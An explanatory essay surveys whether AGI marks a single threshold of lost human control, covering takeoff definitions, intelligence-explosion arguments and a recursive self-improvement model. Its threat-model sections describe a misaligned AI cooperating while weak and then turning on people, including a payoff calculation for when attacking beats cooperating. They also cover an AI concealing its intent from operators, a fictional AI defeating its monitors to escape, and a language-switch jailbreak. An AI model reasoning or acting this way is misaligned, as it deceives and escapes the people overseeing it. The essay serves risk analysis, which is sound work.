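# Is AGI a single threshold after which human control is lost? The threshold picture, its alternatives and what each implies for racing

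## What does it mean to call AGI a threshold?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper on military technology. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it.

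Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two official definitions that differ on how severe the loss must be. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which could include a brief loss. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three degrees of severity. A deviation does some harm and is easy to contain, a bounded loss does great damage and is hard to contain, and a strict loss is permanent and as severe as human extinction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) starts from people's ability to set and achieve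 goals, and concludes that humanity can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence.

One influential view ties these ideas together into what can be called the threshold picture. It contains four separate claims:

1. One level of capability, AGI, matters far more than any other.
2. Capabilities surge once a system reaches it.
3. People then lose control for good.
4. Whoever crosses first decides the outcome for everyone.

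It is easy to accept or reject these as a package, but each can hold where the others fail.

### The four claims, one at a time

Suppose AI systems can do every part of a researcher's job except learn from last week's mistakes. They remain assistants, however good they get at the rest. Once they gain that missing ability, they can do the whole job, so one level of capability matters most. Now suppose instead that AI becomes able to shut down power grids, then three years later to design a pathogen, and only a decade after that to match an ordinary adult's memory. The worst dangers would then arrive years before any system qualified as AGI.

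*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI that can engineer a pandemic, run cyber campaigns against critical infrastructure or carry out all of AI research without people can arrive before or after AGI. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, would replace the word AGI with specific milestones, each tied to its own consequence. Fully automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in capability as AI improves AI. Self-sufficient AI would no longer need people for energy or chips, and could dispense with them. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) goes further and denies that AGI marks any discontinuity in the properties or impacts of AI systems, so a company's announcement of AGI would have no implications for policymakers or for safety. Toner's position seems stronger because it allows that some threshold could matter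 a great deal, but anyone who proposes one would have to specify what happens when AI crosses it.

In such a surge, a company whose newest system equals its best researchers could run a hundred thousand copies of it, and within a month those copies could produce a successor that would have taken people ten years. This would not happen if testing any new idea took a three-month training run and the company had chips for only two runs at a time, because the copies would mostly be waiting in a queue. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, writes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she suspects most people who doubt the extreme risks expect no surge, and think automated science will only make research modestly faster or keep it from slowing down.

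Humans could permanently lose control if a system copied itself into data centres that it could power, repair and defend, and every attempt to shut it down failed. They could also lose control for only a few days if a system escaped its developer's servers, rented computers with stolen money and did expensive damage before cloud providers cut it off and the developer fixed the fault. *The Loss of Control Playbook* calls this a bounded loss. A permanent loss may not happen at an identifiable moment. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects people's ability to change course to fade gradually, but still finds it useful to speak of a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

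Whether the first developer to cross the threshold decides everything depends largely on how far ahead it is and what the lead lets it do. Cotra considers a six-month lead in AI that turns into a lead of centuries in weapons technology. That would probably be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. But if three companies cross within the same few weeks, with systems of about equal power, crossing first may bring little beyond publicity.

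The word "decides" is also ambiguous. A developer can choose the outcome if it keeps control of its system, but if it loses control, it has only triggered the outcome. The threshold picture makes it easy to believe both that people lose control for good at AGI and that the winner gets to choose what happens next, but these beliefs contradict each other.

### A smooth curve can still flip an outcome

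People arguing about takeoff often conflate how fast AI improves, whether it improves in jumps, and whether anything dramatic happens as a result. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, defines a jump, or discontinuity, as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would have suggested (quoted in Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, 2020). She measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier pace.

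That definition does not depend on speed. A field that improves by 1 per cent a year and then gains 20 per cent overnight has jumped about eighteen years ahead, even if it returns to 1 per cent a year the next day. Image generation improved quickly without such a jump. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) describes how one family of image generators went from poor black-and-white faces in 2014 to nearly photorealistic ones by late 2018. Researchers made many small improvements and used more computing power, and no project leapt far ahead of the last.

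A sharp consequence can come from a curve with no jump in it, and a little arithmetic is enough to see how. Take an AI system's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. Let it start at 5 hours and double every four months, so that after t months it is

h(t) = 5 × 2^(t/4) hours.

Suppose a job, such as breaking into a particular computer network, takes a skilled person 40 hours and has no shortcuts. The system's horizon is about 34 hours in month 11, which is not enough. It reaches 40 hours in month 12, after doubling three times from 5 hours, and about 48 hours in month 13. The horizon grew by 19 per cent in each of those months, as it had in every month before, so the curve shows nothing special at month 12, even though that is when the system becomes able to break into the network.

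The "yes" means an even chance of success, so the date that matters depends on how reliable each user needs the AI to be. An attacker who can try ten times without getting caught has a 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. A company that wants AI to run the network needs it to work nearly every time, so it will wait much longer.

Smooth progress is therefore evidence against a jump, but only weak evidence about whether one level of capability matters most, or whether people stay in control once AI reaches it. Smooth progress can still produce a lopsided result. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* gives the example of rifles, which improved only slightly each decade but still gave the nations rich enough to manufacture them a large strategic advantage over those that could not. A dramatic event also does not prove that the capability behind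 it increased suddenly.

### The date of crossing depends on the definition

In the worked example, the system meets a requirement of R hours at month 4 × log₂(R/5). Doubling the requirement postpones the date by four months. Raising it tenfold, from 40 hours to 400, postpones the date by about thirteen months, from month 12 to month 25, which is short in absolute terms but more than doubles the wait. Cotra makes the same observation about real forecasts in another post on Planned Obsolescence, saying that a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast for people who expect powerful AI within a few years.

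Definitions of AGI vary widely. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that existing chatbots were already AGI because they could handle such a wide range of topics and tasks. Legg meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. OpenAI's charter reserves the term for systems that work largely on their own and do better than people at most work of economic value. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scale that accommodates all three definitions. It ranks general systems by how well they perform most cognitive tasks, compared with adults who have the relevant skill.

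| Level | Minimum performance on most cognitive tasks | Whose AGI this is |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Legg |
| Expert | 90th percentile | |
| Exceptional | 99th percentile | OpenAI's charter |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | (superintelligence) |

Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its rivals, as of September 2023, at the Emerging level, and knew of no public system at the Competent level. They wanted people to focus on the whole path rather than on one endpoint. Even so, two of their levels look like candidates for a threshold. They thought Competent AGI might bring rapid social change, and they expected many of the concerns about human extinction to arise only at the Exceptional level and above.

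Two years later Hendrycks and colleagues returned to a single threshold and scored how close models were to it. They defined AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their score gives equal weight to ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from about a century of test results. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

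*A Definition of AGI* warns that a system could reach 90 per cent while still scoring zero on long-term memory storage, and would then suffer from a kind of amnesia. The last ten points might therefore change what a system can do a great deal or very little, depending on which ability comes last. The paper also concedes that other weights would be reasonable, and these would give the same system different scores.

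Even "better than the median person" means different things in two papers from Google DeepMind. Burnell and colleagues compare AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, while Morris and colleagues compare it only with people who already have the skill. An AI system could beat the median adult at programming, since most adults cannot program, and still be worse than most programmers.

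In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested one claim against several families of definition. The claim was that generative AI systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, it held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under definitions based on levels, psychological tests or efficiency in learning new skills, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence of AI replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the results are only illustrative.

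Survey answers vary just as much with the definition. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both forecasts are now out of date, but the 69-year gap between them is still instructive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), points out that the later milestone requires the economy to put AI to work, as well as AI that can do the work. Factories, for example, took decades to turn electricity into higher productivity across whole sectors. The report also finds that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data, even when they use the same definition.

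### Two ways to time a takeoff

If the AGI threshold is unclear, so is "takeoff", because takeoff starts at that threshold. AI Impacts, a research group, loosely describes takeoff as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one, and notes that the criteria for whether it has happened are generally ambiguous. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to a system vastly beyond humanity's combined intellect. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

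*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes the thresholds he places after human level. One is crossover, where the system's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement. Another is the level at which one system matches the capability of all human civilisation. So even the best-known account of a fast takeoff has several thresholds, and human level is the first.

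Measuring takeoff in clock time is attractive because it bears directly on how long governments and other institutions have to react. Its weakness is that the result depends on when AGI is said to have arrived. Someone who agreed in 2023 that chatbots were AGI must now hold that takeoff has been going on for three years, while someone waiting for the system described in OpenAI's charter may hold that it has not begun. Cotra concludes that, in general, a watered-down definition of AGI makes takeoff seem longer than it is.

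Other writers define the milestone by AI's effects on the world. In Barnett's compilation, Paul Christiano looks at how quickly world output doubles, while the economist Robin Hanson thinks AI could bring the doubling time down to months. Tobias Baumann prefers to measure the share of economic activity that comes from autonomous AI systems, which avoids having to decide when AI became "human-level".

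In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. A task counts even if no employer has automated it yet. His best guess was that getting from the first point to the second takes 10,000 times more effective computing power, a measure that counts better algorithms as additional computing power.

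Measuring takeoff by elapsed time can give the opposite result from measuring it by world output. If a company went from AGI to superintelligence in a week and kept the result on its own servers, Bostrom would call the takeoff fast, even though world output had not changed. If AI stalled at human level but became very cheap, output might rise sharply without any takeoff in Bostrom's sense.

The speed at which capabilities improve is a more direct test of whether they surge at AGI than economic output, which may lag behind. Forecasters disagree about how long the lag would be. On the fast view that Cotra sketches, AI takes over AI research and becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology barely changes. New machines and materials then follow rapidly. On the slow view, the feedback loop needs automated chip plants and factories as well as software, so physical signs appear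 before a fully automated scientist does. Ordinary growth figures should therefore reassure people who expect the slow version, but they are very weak evidence against the fast one.

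## Why would anyone expect a sudden jump, and control to be lost at it?

Predictions that machines will quickly overtake people and then take charge are about as old as electronic computers. In 1951, Alan Turing thought that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Rapid progress and loss of control are separate claims that need separate arguments. The main arguments for a jump are based on machines that design machines, human evolution, a missing ingredient and spare computing power. Several of the arguments about control don't depend on a jump.

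### Machines that design better machines

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the statistician I. J. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more, but one with the baby Newton's would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected "explosive" progress to follow, far faster than any science had ever seen, and guessed that it would happen in 1978. He thought a ceiling on machine intelligence was possible but unlikely.

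Three years later, Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its best-known form:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

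Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Many quotations omit his condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. His argument for an intelligence explosion therefore leaves open whether people keep control.

The argument also leaves the speed open. The philosopher David Chalmers restated it in stricter terms in *The Singularity* (2010). In his version, AI as intelligent as an average person leads to AI more intelligent than any person, which leads to AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers allows decades for each step, though he thinks years would be a reasonable guess. He also sets aside cases in which a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention stops the process. All his premises could be true of a process that takes forty years, so they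 support eventual superintelligence much better than they support a jump.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) reviews this argument and about a dozen others. It replies to Good that each turn of the feedback loop would be only a little faster than the last, so progress would not strictly jump, though it might seem to for people living through it. The loop could also start well before anyone recognised AI as human-level. The paper adds that positive feedback loops are common, but very few run fast enough and far enough to dominate the world. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) also argues that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it becomes great at it.

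Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks this misunderstands feedback. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript in which he answers Christiano's essay passage by passage, he compares self-improvement to a nuclear pile. The reaction dies out if each neutron releases 0.999 new ones on average, but keeps growing if each releases 1.001. A tiny improvement can therefore change the outcome completely, but the comparison does not show that AI research has such a critical value. Whether it does depends on measurements, and AI Impacts would find Good's argument strong if quantitative models of the loop implied very fast growth.

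Good's remark about Newton also relies on the premise that human abilities span a narrow range. If they do, a machine that reaches the bottom of the range will soon pass the top. AI Impacts doubts this premise, because people differ a lot in skill and machines compare with them differently on each task. Yudkowsky once made the strongest version of the claim, predicting that AI would spend almost no time between a village idiot and Einstein. Clara Collier observes in *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review in Asterisk magazine, that AI had already spent plenty of time there. This is good evidence against crossing the human range in days, but little evidence against crossing it in a few years.

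### Humans and chimpanzees

The second argument starts from human evolution, the only known case of general intelligence appearing. The human and chimpanzee lineages split only a few million years ago, a short time by evolutionary standards.

1. Human and chimpanzee brains have nearly the same design.
2. Humans build nuclear reactors and spacecraft, which chimpanzees cannot do even badly.
3. A small change in the design of a mind can therefore produce an enormous gain in what it can do.
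4. AI developers may come across such a change, and their systems would then jump.

Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human "brain tech" but less than 10 per cent of humans' impact on the environment. Chimpanzees lack some human abilities entirely, such as building spacecraft, rather than having them to a lesser degree.

Christiano's reply is the best-known answer to this argument, and Ngo quotes it at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Evolution was hardly selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or culture, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could go unused for a long time. Nor does selection favor traits because they will help distant descendants. Human intelligence helps groups enormously, but selection acts mostly on individuals, who gain very little by passing on what they know.

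Christiano expects usefulness to rise much more smoothly in AI than it did in human evolution, because AI developers have cared about it all along. A trait can rise suddenly when selection for it begins. If breeders select horses for coat colour for two hundred years and then switch to speed, speed will shoot up within a few generations, even though nothing special happens to a horse at that speed. On this view, as AI Impacts points out, it should be possible to build something with a chimpanzee-sized brain that is humanlike but somewhat worse, and developers would probably do so on the way to human-level AI.

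Yudkowsky answers that evolution selected humans for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, not for nuclear engineering, yet the same brains turned out to be able to build reactors. So at least one small change opens up many fields at once, and evolution found it without selecting for that breadth. He grants that the curve should look at least somewhat different when developers aim for generality, but sees no reason why it must be smooth.

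Both sides can accept that the simple change existed. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* frames the disagreement better, as being about whether people should be expected to miss such changes. If thousands of researchers are looking for valuable changes, they will probably find a simple and very valuable one early, while the rest of the system is still poor. The chimpanzee comparison predicts a jump only if they find it late. Ngo thought Christiano's reply had weaknesses, but after examining them he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

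Brain size and culture also make the human case a doubtful guide to AI. If humans pulled ahead because of their larger brains, extra hardware should make AI disproportionately better, but AI Impacts argues that developers would be unlikely to leave such a cheap improvement unused until the end. AI Impacts is unsure whether humans succeeded because their individual brains were much better or because language made their groups much better. A species that learns to accumulate knowledge gains a great deal at once, but AI models already learn from what humans have written, so they cannot gain all of that advantage in one later step.

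### The last missing ingredient

Someone who rejects the chimpanzee comparison can still think that intelligence is simple:

1. General intelligence depends on very few insights, perhaps only one.
2. A system that lacks the last insight is not general, however good its other parts are.
3. When a developer finds that insight, its system becomes general all at once.

AI Impacts lists some reasons people give for the first premise. Intelligence evolved fairly quickly. Playing Go might require nearly all the mental moves that other intellectual work does. Or deep learning, the method behind current AI, may already be the one algorithm, in which case developers mainly need more hardware and adjustment. That last possibility would ordinarily suggest steady progress, since hardware accumulates steadily.

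AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. Anyone who expects one here needs to show both that intelligence is unusually simple and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps. Christiano objects to the second premise. If generality is so useful, he argues, designers will accept lower speed, higher cost and other drawbacks to get it as early as possible, so the first general systems will be slow, expensive or otherwise weak. He is arguing against the picture of early AI as a person with a handicap that shrinks to nothing, at which point the system suddenly becomes general.

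Long-term memory is a good test of this disagreement, since GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories in the evaluation by Hendrycks and colleagues. On Christiano's account, developers would first sell clumsy substitutes, such as notes a model writes for itself and rereads, and then improve them. A jump would require these substitutes to be nearly useless until developers built real long-term memory.

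Yudkowsky points to inventions whose earlier attempts were nearly useless. The Wright brothers, for example, built gliders before their first powered aeroplane, not powered aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower. He also thinks it very plausible that the first general AI will be weaker than a human, but denies that this would give people much more time, because its developer could give it a hundred times more computing power, and it might already write code and do arithmetic far better than any early human could.

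AI Impacts separately considers an argument about uneven skills, which resembles the point about code and arithmetic. A machine can replace a person at a job only once it is good enough at every part of it, and by then it will be far better than people at some parts. A car that can drive safely everywhere might be superhuman at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly when such cars arrive. People can often use a machine's strengths earlier, as drivers already do with computer navigation, but not always, since a human driver cannot use a computer's reaction time. So the argument gives some reason to expect jumps in particular skills, but hardly any reason to expect a jump in all skills at once.

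### Computing power waiting for a use

An overhang is a stock of computing power that nobody can yet use well. The argument from overhang says:

1. Finding the right design for AGI takes far more computing power than training one system, and training takes far more than running it.
2. When someone finds the design, there will therefore be enough hardware to run a vast number of copies.
3. The world will go from no AGI systems to a huge population of them almost immediately.

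To illustrate the second step, suppose a company trains a system on 10,000 chips, and each copy needs 10 chips to run. On the day training ends, the company can use the training chips to run 1,000 copies.

AI Impacts replies that all software can be copied like this. When a company releases a better audio player, millions of machines can run it the next day, but each already had a slightly worse one, so computers don't suddenly get much better at playing music. The thousand copies in the example would likewise replace a thousand copies of last year's system. Copying can amplify an existing jump but does not cause one. AI Impacts allows that human-level software appearing in 2018 would have spread fast and changed a lot, because the programs it replaced were so much worse, but that case assumes the jump it is supposed to explain. It also concedes that it may have missed a stronger form of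 the argument.

Christiano makes the same point about money. If it is worth raising some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half that sum to train a less capable one that would still transform it. Investors would therefore use up the overhang before anyone trained an AI capable of taking over.

Yudkowsky doubts that investors behave so smoothly. A board may decline to spend a hundred million dollars on scaling up one system, then agree to do so for a slightly better one because it produced an exciting result. This is the most convincing version of the overhang because it relies on how companies make decisions rather than on the ease of copying. It also shrinks fastest as companies spend more, since a company that already puts most of its chips into its largest systems cannot suddenly give them a hundred times as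 many.

### Why a stronger system might turn on people

Even a very large jump would leave people in control if the new system did what they wanted. Arguments that people would lose control therefore also include the claim that developers may train an AI that pursues a goal they did not intend, and may not notice.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls one version of this sudden loss of control the treacherous turn. An AI with the wrong goals understands that its developers would retrain it or shut it down if they found out. While it is weak, it cooperates, because that serves its goals better than a fight it would lose, so the developers can learn very little about its goals from its good behaviour. Once it is strong enough to win, it stops cooperating without warning.

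None of this requires its abilities to jump. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI, a failed one is worth nothing and continued cooperation is worth 60. If p is its chance of success, attacking pays better when

100p > 60, that is, when p > 0.6.

The AI's chance of success might rise from 59 to 61 per cent in an unremarkable week, and its best choice would switch from cooperating to attacking. If cooperation were worth only 5, attacking would be the better choice at any chance above 5 per cent. An AI that attacked at odds just above that would nearly always fail and give people a clear warning. An AI that expects its chances to keep improving would wait longer than either calculation implies. Whether people get a warning depends on how much an AI can gain by waiting and how well it judges its chances.

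Yudkowsky bases his version of the argument on concealment. An AI that can hide only 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions does nothing suspicious, because its operators would catch it, while an AI that can hide all of it acts. He grants that weaker systems will come first and start to avoid behaviour that their operators can detect and dislike, but he expects most operators to see this as good behaviour and be pleased.

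Economic competition probably would not smooth out a sudden jump in an AI's ability to seize power. AI Impacts discusses whether steady technical progress could bring a sudden change in something like the "ability to take over the world", and compares it with a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful if it fires at 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so buyers would see no sudden gain in value for money. But no customer is paying for an AI that can seize power. That ability would come as a side effect of others, so nobody would bid up its price in advance.

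In 2022 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, described a different way to lose control, which he called the sharp left turn. He expects an AI's abilities to start working across many new fields at once, while the training that made it behave well does not carry over to those fields. He argues that false beliefs get corrected in any field because plans based on them fail, but nothing similar corrects a wrong goal. His main example is humans, whom evolution selected for leaving descendants, but who invented contraception once they understood enough about reproduction.

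Bostrom's AI hides wrong goals it has had all along, whereas Soares's may have nothing to hide until its abilities outgrow its training. Even a perfect search for deception could therefore miss the problem. But Soares's argument depends much more on a sudden change than Bostrom's does. If abilities spread to new fields over several years, developers could see the training fail in one field and repair it before the next. Soares also uses human evolution as his model, so Christiano's reply about chimpanzees applies to his argument too.

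### The first critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares combined these concerns in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, so they cannot choose the systems' goals precisely. In their view, nearly any goal gives a sufficiently capable AI a reason to gain power and remove people who might switch it off. The first AI strong enough to succeed will therefore kill everyone unless its developers got its goals right. Engineers normally solve hard problems by failing and trying again, but here they could not try again after failing. They can practise on weaker systems, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this will not be enough.

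Only some of the steps in these arguments need a jump:

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| An AI with the wrong goals behaves well while it is weak | An AI that understands its situation |
| It turns on people when it expects to succeed | An AI strong enough to win |
| Good behaviour fails in many fields at once | A sudden, broad gain in ability |
| People cannot recover from the first failure | An AI strong enough to win |
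| Practice on weaker systems does not prepare people for it | A jump, or some other large difference between the systems |
| One AI takes over before any other can compete | A jump, or a long lead |

Most of the argument about the book concerns the table's row on practice. The book says that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test". Collier argues that this assumes today's systems are so different from a future superintelligence that studying them teaches nothing. She thinks people will have more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is fast. She complains that the book gives fast takeoff only two sentences in its introduction. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff.

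In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms defends the book on this point. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid detected late. People already have spacecraft and much of the knowledge needed to deflect it, but they get only one attempt because a miss would kill everyone. Similarly, he argues, weaker AI lets people practice on related and probably easier problems, but they still get only one attempt at the final one. Harms also points out that the book does not require a single AI to pull ahead, and that it discusses thousands of superhuman systems waiting until an attack would work.

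Harms is right that smooth progress does not make the first failure with a strong enough system any less final. But a first attempt can still succeed. A surgeon's first heart operation also allows no second try for that patient, and it usually succeeds because the surgeon has practised on very similar cases. Success depends on how closely the practice resembles the real thing. Harms finds it hard to say whether the first dangerous AI will be much like current models. It might be the first to put serious effort into scheming, since scheming would not have helped the weaker ones.

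In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier withdrew her claim that the book depends on an intelligence explosion, but still held that it needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems. She also questioned whether any misaligned superintelligence would be able to take over the world. That depends on how people and other AI systems respond as well as on the AI's intelligence. Biologists told her that the bioengineering in takeover scenarios would need many rounds of slow physical experiments. She therefore expects a wide range of ability in which AI beats human experts but cannot take over alone. If she is right, people may see several failed takeover attempts by systems much closer than today's to one that could succeed.

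The same comments include a long dispute over the book's story, in which a company leaves an AI called Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight and it decides to escape. Collier says Sable wakes up with a completely new ability and desire. Another commenter replies that Sable's abilities differ from earlier models' only in degree, since they come from three technical advances, about as many as separate one real generation of models from the next. This commenter also notes that the book says Sable's thoughts are not unprecedented. A third still sees a jump, because Sable develops a new way of thinking that makes it more capable and defeats its monitors at the same time. That commenter thinks the story could have avoided the jump, since an update that scrambled the AI's reasoning could break the monitors without making it more capable.

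The book can cite real failures. Developers trained chatbots to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes in English, but in 2024 users could still get around the training by asking in Portuguese. Collier accepts that people have made predictable mistakes of this kind, but notes that many safety methods have worked. She would agree that the chance of catastrophe is unacceptably high. But the book claims that catastrophe is certain with anything developers now plan to do. Past failures cannot establish that, so the claim depends on a sudden jump. The case for serious danger holds up quite well without one.

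The philosopher William MacAskill, another critic of the book, made the same distinction when its defenders replied to him. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argued that nobody can be more than 90 per cent confident that everything will go right, which leaves at least a 10 per cent chance that a race to superintelligence ends in ruin. MacAskill responded that this was neither the book's claim nor the one he was disputing. He said he did not think all would be well as long as AI progress stayed on trend, and he favoured trying many kinds of safety measure at once. He wrote that someone could consistently put the risk at 10 per cent and still hold that only a global moratorium could reduce it, but he did not know anyone who held that view.

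## When would AI that improves AI accelerate on its own?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard economic model of research to derive a number that plays the same role for AI research as the neutron count in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile. The number compares how much each improvement speeds up later research with how quickly good ideas get harder to find. The paper uses it to study when AI would reach self-sustaining acceleration, which is progress that keeps speeding up even when human labour and computing power stop growing.

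Some writers avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it for very different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without people. Such a system could still improve more and more slowly if good ideas ran out fast enough. Research could also accelerate while people were still doing part of it.

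### From research to a feedback loop

The starting point is a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency. If a new training method reaches the same capability with half the computing power, A doubles. Measured by the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, A rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. In Jones's model, the speed of improvement depends on the number of researchers, L, and on A itself:

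dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β).

Both exponents are elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. λ is usually below one, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. If β is 0.6, raising A by 1 per cent raises yearly improvement by only 0.4 per cent, so A grows by a smaller percentage each year. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the elasticity of yearly improvement with respect to A is well below one, and steady growth has required more and more researchers.

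AI adds a second route. Let C stand for AI capabilities, which depend on algorithms and on the computing power used for training. More capable AI does more research, which produces better algorithms and then more capable AI. The strength of this route is the product of the elasticities along it, so the total effect of A on its own improvement is:

total elasticity = (direct effect of A on research) + (effect of A on C) × (effect of C on research).

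Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, as above. Suppose also that 1 per cent better algorithms make AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and that 1 per cent more capable AI speeds up research by 0.8 per cent. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. If the same gain in capability sped up research twice as much, and nothing else changed, the total would be 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.2.

### Below, at and above one

Progress accelerates by itself if the total elasticity is greater than one. With people and chips held constant, A grows at a rate proportional to A raised to the power of that total, so each doubling takes 2^(1 − total) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes twelve months.

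| Total elasticity | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 42 months | 20 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

At 0.8, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last. At 1, they all take the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. At 1.2, each takes about 13 per cent less time than the last, and an unlimited number of doublings would fit into a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. That time is about 7.7 times the length of the first doubling, or less than eight years in this example.

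No real process would get that far, because the fiftieth doubling in the example would have to take about ten hours, less time than many single experiments need. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that a singularity is impossible unless the time needed to go round the loop shrinks towards zero, and that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching a singularity, for example if A grows at a rate proportional to A × log A. But a model that eventually breaks down can still describe a very large increase before that point.

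Crossing the threshold would also be hard to notice. At a total elasticity of 0.99, each doubling takes 0.7 per cent longer than the last, and at 1.01 it takes 0.7 per cent less time. The tenth doubling would be only about 6 per cent longer or shorter than the first. In a nuclear pile the difference quickly becomes obvious because neutrons reproduce in a tiny fraction of a second, whereas new AI models take months.

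Visible acceleration also doesn't prove that AI has crossed the threshold. The test holds people and chips constant, but AI companies keep adding both, which can speed up progress even when the feedback from AI improving AI is well below one.

### Is the loop strong enough today?

To test the condition against data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into one quantity, research effort. The condition then becomes a product:

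return to research × effect of capabilities on research effort × effect of algorithms on capabilities > 1.

The return to research is roughly the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, and it already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. When growth is steady, the return equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. By one widely used estimate, algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Research staff and the world's stock of AI chips have also grown roughly threefold a year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at about 1.

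They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Across past models, 1 per cent more computing power came with a rise of about 0.065 points, and they assume that 1 per cent better algorithms have the same effect. To keep the loop going, that 0.065-point rise must produce at least 1 per cent more research effort, so a full point must add about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

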